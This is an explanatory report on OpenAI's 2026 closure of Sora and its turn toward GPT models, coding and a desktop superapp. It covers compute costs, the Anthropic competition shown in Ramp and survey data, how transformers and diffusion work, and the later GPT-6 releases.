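The strongest evidence that compute mattered is that OpenAI canceled the training of a new video model for ChatGPT after working out the cost, just as the Sora team was about to start. Jin and Toonkel explained that video models cost far more to create than language models because they have to interpret moving scenes. Sora was also falling behind. People in the industry told Field that rival models were better, and The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* reported that Chinese models already outperformed it at lower prices. To stay in the video business, OpenAI would have had to spend much more than it was already losing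 on the app.

The Decoder thought falling use was probably the deciding factor, reasoning that OpenAI would not close a fast-growing app. It recalled that Altman had said at the launch that he would discontinue Sora if it did not satisfy users. OpenAI has not cited a lack of users as a reason. Seven weeks before the closure, Simo said on a podcast that Sora was "really nailing creation".

Compute and falling use explain the closure better together than separately. OpenAI might have found the chips for a video app that kept growing, and it could have left an unpopular one running if it had been cheap to run. Falling use can't be the whole explanation, because an app with fewer users also needs fewer chips. If the app had been the only problem, OpenAI could have closed it and kept selling video to developers, or offered video to the 900 million people who used ChatGPT every week, but it did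 neither.

Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* made the case for legal and reputational risk, pointing out that closing Sora removed a whole category of copyright and safety problems before an IPO. Closing Sora did have that effect, but there is little sign that this was OpenAI's reason for doing it. The worst disputes came in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI responded by tightening its rules, then spent the winter expanding Sora's use of famous characters with Disney's permission. Companies rarely admit to legal worries, so OpenAI's silence on the subject proves little. Still, even Gregory, who would have liked the harm to be the reason, complained that things seemed to change only for business reasons.

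The planned public offering is a somewhat better supported explanation. According to Jin and Toonkel, OpenAI was tightening its spending ahead of the IPO, which led executives to look more critically at Sora. At the time, a listing looked possible in the fourth quarter of 2026. Citing The Information, Zitron reports in *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO* that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, thought this was too early, partly because she was unsure that revenue would grow fast enough to cover the company's spending commitments. Her doubts count against the idea that OpenAI closed Sora to meet a firm date, but they also show that she had good reason to want less spending whenever the listing came.

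An approaching IPO would explain why executives cared about a loss equal to 1.5% of revenue. The number of chips Sora used and the number of users it had lost better explain why they closed it rather than an expensive hardware project that had nothing to sell.

### Has OpenAI offered video since?

Reports in March disagreed about whether OpenAI would move video into ChatGPT. The Hollywood Reporter wrote that OpenAI still planned to, while The Information said it had shelved the idea. OpenAI added to the confusion by editing its farewell post. The Decoder noticed that the post at first said goodbye to "Sora" and later to "the Sora app", which left open the possibility that OpenAI would keep using the model elsewhere.

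Axios correctly reported, citing OpenAI's own statement, that ChatGPT would not support video generation. The Decoder later added that an internal memo had ruled out Sora in ChatGPT because other work needed the compute more. Earlier reports that ChatGPT would include video were probably out of date rather than invented. In early February, Simo had hinted at video in ChatGPT, and Jin and Toonkel found that OpenAI first planned to keep selling video generation there, then decided to drop Sora altogether.

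Friar had not ruled out creative tools, saying "It's not a 'never.'" OpenAI has since come closest to video with short animations. On 4 November 2026 it released Images 2.6, which lets ChatGPT users make animated GIFs from a description or a photo, according to gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT can now turn text prompts and photos into animated GIFs* (2026). Each GIF is a series of images in which the subject stays recognizable, and users can change the speed or edit single frames. The GIFs don't replace Sora 2, which made video with synchronized speech and sound effects.

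Sora may return under another company. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a plan to bring the model back. OpenAI was in talks to hand it to a startup founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa and Peebles, who had led Sora at OpenAI. The startup wants to rebuild Sora as a professional tool for filmmakers, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. The two companies had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model's weights, the learned numbers it would need to run Sora on its own chips.

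## How strong was the competition from Anthropic?

When OpenAI turned toward coding and business customers in March 2026, it still had more business customers and revenue than Anthropic. But Anthropic was growing several times as fast, and within about two months the best-known data on AI purchases by businesses showed more of them paying Anthropic than OpenAI. OpenAI's leaders had good reason to worry, although part of Anthropic's success seems to have had little to do with its products.

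Simo told staff at the March meeting that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which summarized the Wall Street Journal's report. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, drawing on the same report, described Anthropic's rise as the immediate trigger for the new strategy. Anthropic had pursued far fewer projects than OpenAI and had stayed out of image, audio and video generation.

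### Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a coding agent similar to Codex. Claude Code became available to the general public in May 2025. When Anthropic announced $30 billion of new funding in February 2026, it said Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. It said weekly users had also doubled over the same six weeks and business subscriptions had quadrupled, but it did not give the number of users.

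Claude Code brought in less than a fifth of Anthropic's $14 billion in annualized revenue. Coding as a whole must have brought in more, because other companies' coding tools, such as Cursor, also run on Claude models. In January Anthropic launched Cowork, which applies Claude Code's abilities to office work and came with eleven plugins for jobs like sales, law and finance. OpenAI was pitching Codex for similar work, but Brockman admitted to Kantrowitz in April that non-programmers found the Codex app hard to use because they ran into setup errors only a developer would understand.

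Brockman also explained how OpenAI had fallen behind in coding. Its models had always had the best scores in programming competitions, he said, but it had neglected the "last mile of usability". The models had no exposure to companies' real codebases, which are messier than short, tidy competition problems. OpenAI began working seriously on this around the middle of 2025. A team listed the gaps and built environments for training models on ordinary software engineering, including odd interruptions. OpenAI had launched Codex a month before Claude Code's general release, so by this account its problem was the product's performance on real code, not a late start.

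### Why coding came first

Code is unusually easy to check because, unlike a marketing plan, it can be run and tested. During training, developers can reward a model for passing tests without having a person grade its work. An agent can use the same kind of test to check its work for a customer. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, predicted in *2025* (2025), its report on business spending, that models would keep improving fastest in subjects like math and programming, where answers can be verified.

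Coding agents also use far more tokens than chatbots, so they bring in more revenue when customers pay by use. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) found that token-heavy coding accounted for much of Anthropic's growing share of big companies' AI budgets.

Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses spent $4 billion on AI coding tools in 2025, up from $550 million the year before, and more than they spent on AI for any other department. Engineers are expensive, so a tool that saves them a little time can justify a large bill. Many developers also try a tool on their own and then persuade their employer to buy it, so the seller has less work to do to find customers.

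### Which company businesses paid

The most regular measure comes from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for other businesses. Each month it calculates the share of its customers that paid an AI company any amount. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reported a sample of more than 50,000 American businesses in spring 2026.

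| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| April 2026, revised method | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| May 2026, revised method | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| June 2026, revised method | 39.5% | 42.4% |

Ramp's index counts a business with one $20 subscription the same as one that spends millions. It also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. Ramp's customers may be more willing than most companies to buy AI, a criticism Ramp calls fair.

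News outlets reported in May that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in April. A month later, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* revised the method to better capture large companies' spending, and both companies' shares jumped. Ramp said Anthropic "remained" the leader, but the monthly changes it gave imply that OpenAI was still about a point ahead in April and that Anthropic passed it in May. The old method evidently missed many of OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI's sharp drop in April may have been smaller than it looked.

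On 18 March, Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported a more alarming figure for OpenAI from the same company's data: Anthropic was getting over 73% of the money spent by companies buying AI tools for the first time. Ten weeks earlier the two companies had split that money evenly, and in early December OpenAI had led by 60 to 40. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* counted buyers rather than spending and found that about 70% of first-time buyers chose Anthropic over OpenAI. Simo had spoken to her staff before Axios published, so she can't have been reacting to the article, though OpenAI could presumably see the trend in its own sales.

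These figures leave out every company that already had an AI supplier. Suppose 360 out of 1,000 businesses pay OpenAI and 200 pay Anthropic. Next month, ten businesses buy AI for the first time; seven choose Anthropic and three choose OpenAI. Anthropic has won 70% of the new buyers, but OpenAI still leads 363 to 207. If Anthropic kept gaining four customers a month on OpenAI, it would need 40 months in total to catch up.

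Anthropic actually closed a gap of about that size in three or four months, so first-time buyers can't have been the main cause. Between January and February, the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only 0.8 percentage points, while Anthropic's share rose by 4.9. Unless many businesses stopped paying for AI that month, most of Anthropic's new customers were already paying another AI provider.

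At first, most businesses that bought from Anthropic kept paying OpenAI too. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that 79% of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI, and that each company was losing about 4% of its customers a month. If businesses had been leaving OpenAI for Anthropic in large numbers, OpenAI would have been losing customers faster.

By spring this was changing. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported in May that 52% of businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both. Applied to the original April shares, that figure implies that roughly 12% of all businesses paid only Anthropic and 9% or 10% paid only OpenAI, compared with about 4% and 20% in January. Some of the Anthropic-only group may have had OpenAI contracts that Ramp's old method missed, but the change is too large to dismiss.

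Anthropic was strongest among the businesses that buy the most AI. In March it already led among software, finance and professional services firms, and by 66% to 59% among companies backed by venture capital, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). OpenAI led in every other industry. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expected the other industries to follow within months, because early adopters' choices had been good predictors before.

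### What large companies reported

Two venture capital firms surveyed business buyers that winter, and each found that the company it had invested in was ahead. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, questioned about 500 American decision-makers and combined their answers with its own model of the market. In December 2025 it estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. It put the shares two years earlier at 50% for OpenAI and 12% for Anthropic. In coding alone, it estimated that Anthropic had 54% and OpenAI 21%.

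In January, Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz reported on a survey of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in finished products or daily operations and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models. Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI, and the sample was not random. It probably overrepresented companies that were unusually advanced in using AI.

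The bias of the two investors may explain some of the disagreement, but the surveys also measured different things. Menlo's market-share figures appear to cover only the API, not ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions for staff. Wang and colleagues left out coding startups, which are among the heaviest users of Claude, and studied the kind of large company that had often signed up with OpenAI early and seen no reason to leave. Both surveys found Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in software development, though Wang and colleagues found that large companies still used Microsoft's GitHub Copilot more than any other coding tool.

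OpenAI's leaders could therefore have seen the danger before March. Menlo published its estimate eight days after Altman's code red, which was about improving ChatGPT. But anyone at OpenAI who preferred the January survey's forecast had little reason to hurry. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that the executives surveyed expected OpenAI to keep 53% of their spending in 2026, with 18% each going to Anthropic and Google.

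Google was the more urgent threat in December and remained a serious one. Menlo estimated that Google had tripled its share of business spending on models in two years, from 7% to 21%. Gemini 3 Pro led most major tests when it was released but trailed Claude on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs. The big companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed used Gemini for many kinds of work but much less for coding. Ramp found that fewer than 5% of businesses paid Google for AI, but that figure is surely too low, because many get Gemini with the Workspace office software they already buy. Google was thus competing mainly for ChatGPT's users and for general office work, while Anthropic was stronger among programmers.

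### Revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion at the end of February, up 17% from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. The company calculates this figure by multiplying its revenue for the last four weeks by 12, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI hit $25B annualized revenue by February's end*. Anthropic's figure was above $19 billion in early March, double its level at the end of 2025, according to Hwang, a reporter for DigitalToday. Anthropic had therefore added more than twice as much annualized revenue as OpenAI in about two months. For all of 2025, OpenAI's revenue had been about three times Anthropic's.

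Figures like these hold only if a good month repeats, and they leave out costs. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter.

The research group Epoch AI extended both companies' past growth and estimated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion in annualized revenue. Its range for the date was February 2026 to April 2027, and it warned that growth this fast often slows. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was already above $30 billion, while OpenAI had just put its own at about $24 billion.

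In a memo to OpenAI staff that month, Dresser claimed that Anthropic's figure was about $8 billion too high, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*. Her complaint concerned sales through Amazon and Google, which offer Claude to their own cloud customers and share the revenue, as Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* explained. In a hypothetical sale where a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $25, Anthropic could report either $100 or $75. Subtracting Dresser's $8 billion would leave Anthropic with about $22 billion, slightly less than OpenAI, so which company was bigger in April depended on how Anthropic counted these sales.

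It matters much less to the contest for business customers. Businesses supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, or around $10 billion a year. Even if Dresser's lower figure was right and consumers supplied a third of Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic would have been earning over $14 billion a year from businesses.

### Had OpenAI caught up by April?

Brockman told Kantrowitz in April that "we are caught up" and that people who compared OpenAI's coding product directly with its competitors' tended to prefer it, but he gave no figures. He conceded that OpenAI still had work to do on front-end code, the part of a program that users see.

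Some outsiders partly agreed with Brockman. Kharazian wrote in March that Codex and Claude Code were "roughly comparable", that Codex was arguably better on certain benchmarks, and that it cost less. His *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, published by Ramp, called Codex "pretty good" and noted that customers could switch between the two at very little cost. But Kharazian is an economist giving his opinion, and he had not tested the products against each other. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, described developers moving back to OpenAI to use GPT-5.5. But that model was newer than the one OpenAI was selling when Brockman spoke, and the developers were also leaving Anthropic because of tighter usage limits and worse performance. Brockman's claim about the product was plausible, but the evidence for it was thin.

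He was clearly wrong if he meant sales to businesses. Kharazian found it strange that Anthropic could charge more for a similar product, ration it because it was short of chips, and still gain customers. His tentative explanation was that Claude had become cool. OpenAI had faced a backlash over an agreement with the Department of Defense, and the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had both made it public that they were using Claude. In March the department designated Anthropic a security risk, though a judge temporarily blocked the decision. Anthropic's share of businesses rose by a record 6.3 points that month. If Kharazian was right, a better coding agent could solve only part of OpenAI's problem.

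Evans (2026), a technology analyst, doubted OpenAI's position for a different reason. He thought its many side projects were attempts to find a more durable advantage than a model that competitors could match, and he still could not see what its advantage would be in coding or office work. Anthropic had the same weakness. By June its customers were complaining about their bills, and a consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). But Anthropic had not yet lost its lead. Its share of businesses rose again in June while OpenAI's barely moved, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

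## Why did OpenAI put its compute into GPT models rather than video?

Anthropic won its business customers with language models and stayed out of video. In March 2026 OpenAI chose to concentrate on language models too. Brockman said in April that the GPT series and Sora had too little technology in common for a company short of chips to develop both. He also said he expected the GPT series to lead to AGI. He was mostly right about how little technology the two shared, and OpenAI's models have improved very quickly since. OpenAI could choose between them without knowing whether the GPT series would lead to AGI.

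### How a GPT model generates text

A GPT model is a transformer, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens. Its main operation, attention, lets the calculation for each token draw on the tokens before it. The model produces text in a loop:

1. Software splits the prompt into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers.
2. The network processes these numbers and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
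3. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text.
4. The network runs again on the longer text, and the loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end.

After "The cat sat on the", a GPT model might give "mat" a probability of 60% and "sofa" 10%. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of existing text, and the training software adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Reasoning models also generate one token at a time, but they write a long stretch of working before the answer.

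### How Sora turned noise into video

Sora used diffusion, which starts from random noise and turns it into a whole clip over many steps. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the design that Sora later used. Peebles did the work as an intern at Meta before he joined OpenAI and led Sora.

To train such a model on images, software mixes a real image with random noise:

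noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 0.25, the original has half its usual strength and the noise has 87%. The network predicts the noise in the noisy image, and training reduces the average squared difference between that prediction and the noise the software added. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise, then repeatedly has the network predict the noise and removes a little of it. Peebles and Xie used 250 of these steps when they measured image quality.

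Doing this to every pixel would take too much computing, so another network compresses the image first. It reduces a color image 256 pixels wide and high from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. The software then cuts the compressed image into square patches, which the transformer handles much as a GPT model handles tokens. Reducing the patch width from four units to two increases the number of tokens from 64 to 256. For the largest network, this raised the computation per pass from 29.1 billion operations to 118.6 billion, although the number of learned values stayed almost the same.

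Earlier diffusion models had mostly used a network called the U-Net. Peebles and Xie found that a transformer could replace it, and that images improved steadily as they used more compute, whether through a larger network or more patches. They tested only still images, but the result suggested that diffusion models might improve with scale as reliably as language models had.

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) described how Sora extended the method to video. Sora compressed video in both time and space, then cut it into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a moment. It learned to predict the clean patches instead of the noise, which is nearly equivalent because subtracting the noise from a noisy patch gives the clean one. When a user requested a clip, a GPT model first expanded the short prompt into a detailed description. The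 software then arranged random patches in a grid of the right length and shape, Sora removed the noise, and a decoder turned the result into pixels.

Peebles said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that when earlier systems built a video piece by piece, the quality tended to drop as the clip went on. Generating the whole clip at once fixed this, he said. It also lets each patch use information from every other patch, so a dog that walks behind a tree is more likely to look like the same dog when it reappears.

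Generating video takes a lot of compute. A clip twice as long has twice as many patches and four times as many pairs of patches to compare, and the network processes the whole clip at every step. OpenAI hasn't published these figures for Sora, but if a clip had 20,000 patches and took 50 steps, the network would process a million patches. A GPT model that gives a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token question processes only about 1,500 tokens, because the serving software stores earlier calculations and reuses them. A patch and a token may take different amounts of compute, since the networks may differ in size, but a gap that wide helps explain why video needed so many chips.

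### What the two could share

Sora and the GPT models are both transformers, run on the same kinds of chips, and improve with more compute. Sora's developers said they took the idea of patches from the tokens of language models. But most of the expensive work on the two is still done separately.

| | What they can share | What each needs for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Chips, and experience of running them at scale | Its own run, which does not improve the other model |
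| Data | Text that describes videos | Mostly text and code for GPT, mostly video for Sora |
| Serving software | Chips and basic transformer code | One token at a time for GPT, repeated passes over a whole clip for Sora |
| Reinforcement learning | The general method | Its own practice tasks and ways of grading them |

The most important reason is probably reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces what worked. It began with math and code, which software can check. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had since extended it to other work by having AI grade the results against a list of criteria, but that a poem is much harder to grade. Video is also hard to grade, since no simple test shows whether a clip is funny or whether a glass broke realistically. A better practice environment for coding can improve ChatGPT, Codex and the API all at once, but it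 doesn't improve Sora.

Brockman also said the stages of training multiply each other's effects. A better base model makes fewer mistakes when it practices, so it learns faster. If he is right, compute used on one line of models does more good than the same amount split between two.

Text's advantage over video is less clear for data. Peebles said that video contains much less intelligence per bit than text, but that there is so much more of it that he found it hard to imagine running out. That makes video attractive to a company short of data, but OpenAI said it was short of chips, which makes text the better use of its compute.

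### Brockman's argument

In the April interview Brockman made four claims that together support the decision:

- Sora and the GPT series are separate technologies, so OpenAI would have to pay to develop each.
- OpenAI lacks the compute for even its two most important products, a personal assistant and an agent that solves hard problems.
- The GPT series will lead to AGI.
- Further progress depends on seeing how people use the models in real work.

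Brockman called Sora's models "incredible" but "a different branch of the tech tree". The comparison above mostly supports this. The GPT branch covers more than text, though. Brockman included speech in it, and he said that ChatGPT's popular image generator also uses the GPT architecture, which is why OpenAI could keep investing in it. When he and Kantrowitz talked about "text models", they meant everything that OpenAI builds on GPT technology.

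This also means video doesn't have to belong to the other branch. Researchers had made video with token-by-token transformers before Sora, and OpenAI's 2024 report cited some of their work. OpenAI could try the same with a GPT model, though it would have to keep the quality from declining over a long clip. So Brockman gave a good reason to stop developing Sora as OpenAI had built it, but a weaker reason to leave video altogether.

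His claim about compute is hard to check because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its chips. He said that almost every sound idea in the field now gives good results, and that deciding who gets the compute was becoming more painful, even as OpenAI spent heavily on data centers. His account is at least consistent with OpenAI's decision to cancel the training of a new video model once it had worked out the cost.

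He made his strongest claims about AGI, saying that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go and had "line of sight" to AGI. As evidence, he described a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and got a solution from an OpenAI model in 12 hours. He also said that new models in December 2025 had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. He said a website that once took him months to build had taken several prompts and about four hours during 2025, and now took a single request.

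These examples show how quickly the models were becoming useful, but progress could still slow down before the same approach reaches AGI. Brockman's idea of AGI was also fairly narrow, because it didn't require physical skills such as loading a dishwasher. He expected an AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer, and he estimated that OpenAI was 70% to 80% of the way there.

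His last claim, about real work, links the research to the products. When office workers use an agent, OpenAI can see where the agent fails and train the next model on those failures. OpenAI learned much less about office work from people making funny clips in Sora.

Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on GPT models. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes", and said a company in this field has to make a bet.

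Brockman had talked about technology in April, but by September his reason had more to do with the market. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI canceled Sora because it couldn't give priority to the "more entertainment aspect of consumer". Both reasons applied to the Sora app, an entertainment product that didn't run on GPT technology, but neither explains all of OpenAI's choices by itself. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator, which many people use for fun but which runs on GPT technology. It also kept its robotics research, which uses Sora's technology, because Brockman thinks robots will be transformative.

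### The case for world models

A world model predicts how an environment will change, such as where a ball will roll after someone kicks it. Researchers who doubt Brockman's claim about AGI often say that an intelligent system needs such a model and that text alone won't provide a good one. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* set out the views of several.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks language models understand little logic and nothing of the physical world, have no permanent memory, and can't reason properly or break a large plan into smaller ones. He is working on world models instead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less dismissive, but he thinks AGI will take further breakthroughs as well as larger language models.

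OpenAI had made part of this case itself when it introduced Sora in 2024, calling the ability to understand and simulate the real world "an important milestone for achieving AGI". Its technical report described videos in which a painter's brushstrokes stayed on the canvas and a man left bite marks in a burger. Nobody had programmed these effects, which appeared as the model got larger. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that Sora got the physics of breaking glass wrong and didn't always show food changing correctly when someone ate it.

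Peebles thought Sora 2 had improved on this. When a user asked for a basketball player to make a shot and the player missed, earlier models would bend the ball's path into the hoop. In Sora 2, the ball usually bounced off the backboard. He hoped scientists would one day run biology experiments inside such a model. But he said that would need another big advance, comparable to GPT-4, while GPT-5 was already helping to improve results in mathematics. So even the head of Sora thought video was a generation or more behind language models in how useful it was to science. He also said language models develop internal world models, because predicting the next word often requires some grasp of how things work.

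The critics want different things, and few of them give OpenAI a reason to have kept Sora. LeCun has long argued that a model should predict an abstract summary of what happens next rather than every pixel, so he is unlikely to have chosen a video generator. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, want AI to learn from its own experience rather than from human knowledge. Jerry Tworek, who helped create OpenAI's reasoning models before he left, is building simulations of human work in which AI can learn skills. Brockman described a similar effort at OpenAI, which built practice environments for software engineering. These objections apply to models that learn only from existing text, and OpenAI's models now learn in other ways too.

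François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, ranked current language models very low because they have to relearn everything outside the subjects they were trained on. By contrast, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind compared predicting tokens to evolution, a simple rule that produces great complexity at a large enough scale.

### Two separate claims

People in this debate conflate two independent claims. The first is that GPT models can reach AGI without a major new approach, and the second is that a company in OpenAI's position should not pay for both GPT models and video models.

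OpenAI's decision depended mainly on what its next batch of chips could do in each branch, so Brockman could have defended it without his sweeping claim about AGI. Even if LeCun is right that GPT models will stop short of AGI, they could still do enough office work and programming to earn far more per chip than video, and OpenAI would still have been right to choose them. A company with plenty of chips might also develop video even if Brockman is right about AGI, because video is a good business or because robots need it.

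If world models turn out to be essential to AGI, a company that stopped developing them would have trouble catching up. OpenAI limited that risk by continuing the Sora research for robotics, but Peebles left within weeks of the decision.

### What the GPT line has produced since

| Model | Released in 2026 | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | $2.50 / $15 |
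| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | $5 / $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Between April and September | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | $2 / $10 |

Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud, the model OpenAI had needed chips for when it closed Sora. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reported that it was the first model OpenAI had fully retrained since GPT-4.5, and that most recent models had been refinements of an existing base. Brockman said it contained about two years of research.

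The first results were good but not dramatic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that the model scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, compared with 75.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on a public test of fixing real software problems, less than a percentage point above GPT-5.4 and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 64.3%. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, though OpenAI said it used far fewer tokens for the same work. An internal version also helped find a new proof in combinatorics, the mathematics of how separate objects fit together.

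GPT-6 Astra was a much bigger advance. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site, its largest training run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In April, GPT-5.5 had scored 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra scored 98% on a revised version of that tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests Chollet created to measure how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks, so it is now hard to argue that such models rank very low by his standard.

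Astra was also better and faster than GPT-5.6 Sol at operating a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI then concentrated on cost. It cut Astra's price by a fifth with GPT-6.2. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that the smaller Sol model costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original Astra, released ten weeks earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task.

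Coding, a main reason for the March decision, improved less. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent, and that Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor. Both new models often guessed when they lacked the answer to a factual question, with hallucination rates of 59% and 55%. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained that the models got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

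In April, Brockman predicted "much better models" within the year, and he was clearly right. In September he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to judge. His April standard for AGI was the ability to do almost any intellectual task on a computer. By that standard, Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is impressive but leaves much undone.

The models have also weakened some of LeCun's objections. Brockman told Stratechery that agents now get surprisingly far by writing notes and rereading them later, which gives them a kind of lasting memory even though the network doesn't change. In a preview of Artificial Analysis's test of how well language models plan and act in the physical world, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 79 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 75. The test consists mostly of basic tasks and compares language models with each other rather than with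 world models, so it can't show which branch will produce the better robot. It does show that models from the GPT branch have some ability to plan and act outside a computer.

### Where video has gone without OpenAI

Video models have kept improving. By November 2026, the usual clip ran for 15 to 30 seconds, compared with 10 for Sora 2 at launch, and buyers expected clips to include sound, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). One of the three best models had open weights, which anyone can download. A November ranking in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) put two versions of ByteDance's Seedance sixth and seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth.

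Both rankings are based on votes by people who compared clips without knowing which model made them. These votes measure what viewers like, and a clip can be popular even if its physics is wrong. The rankings show that OpenAI gave up its place in a growing and crowded market, but they are little help in judging whether video models are getting closer to simulating the world.

A company can work on video and still build a leading language model, as Google has. It makes the Veo video models and the Genie world models, which generate scenes a user can move around in, and its Gemini 4 Carbon ranked just below GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index. But Google designs its own AI chips and can pay for research out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI spends more than it earns. Anthropic, which had no video business, had the top model on the same index.

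## What is the superapp, and how is it built?

The superapp is OpenAI's single application for chat, coding, browsing and agents. OpenAI built it by extending the Codex app, whose harness could already run many kinds of work besides programming. OpenAI's bet on GPT models depended on people giving those models real tasks, but in March 2026 customers still had to choose between three separate applications to do so.

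### The plan in March and April 2026

In a staff memo that became public on 19 March, Simo blamed "too many apps and stacks" for scattered effort, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Plans Launch of Desktop 'Superapp'*. A stack is the set of software layers underneath an app, so she was complaining about duplicated engineering as well as the number of products. She wrote on X that companies go through phases of exploration and refocus, and that OpenAI should commit more to bets that were starting to work, such as Codex. TechSpot reported that Brockman would help with the product's design and the technical changes. The plan at first covered only the desktop and left the mobile app unchanged, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*.

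In its funding announcement of 31 March, OpenAI promised an "agent-first experience", a single system that understands what a user wants and acts across applications and files. It argued that models were now so capable that their usability limited people more than the models' intelligence did.

Brockman gave the most technical account in April. He told Kantrowitz that people would be able to ask the app for anything they wanted their computer to do, even changing a laptop setting they had forgotten how to find. The AI would remember their conversations whether they were chatting, coding or doing office work. But he thought the shared harness underneath was much more important than the app itself. OpenAI had several slightly different harnesses and was merging them into one. It could then add a small plugin for a field like finance or law, though he expected most users wouldn't need one. He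 said the complete version would arrive in pieces over the next couple of months.

### How the agent loop works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explained in detail how the Codex harness carries out the actions a model requests. His example was a request to add a diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project:

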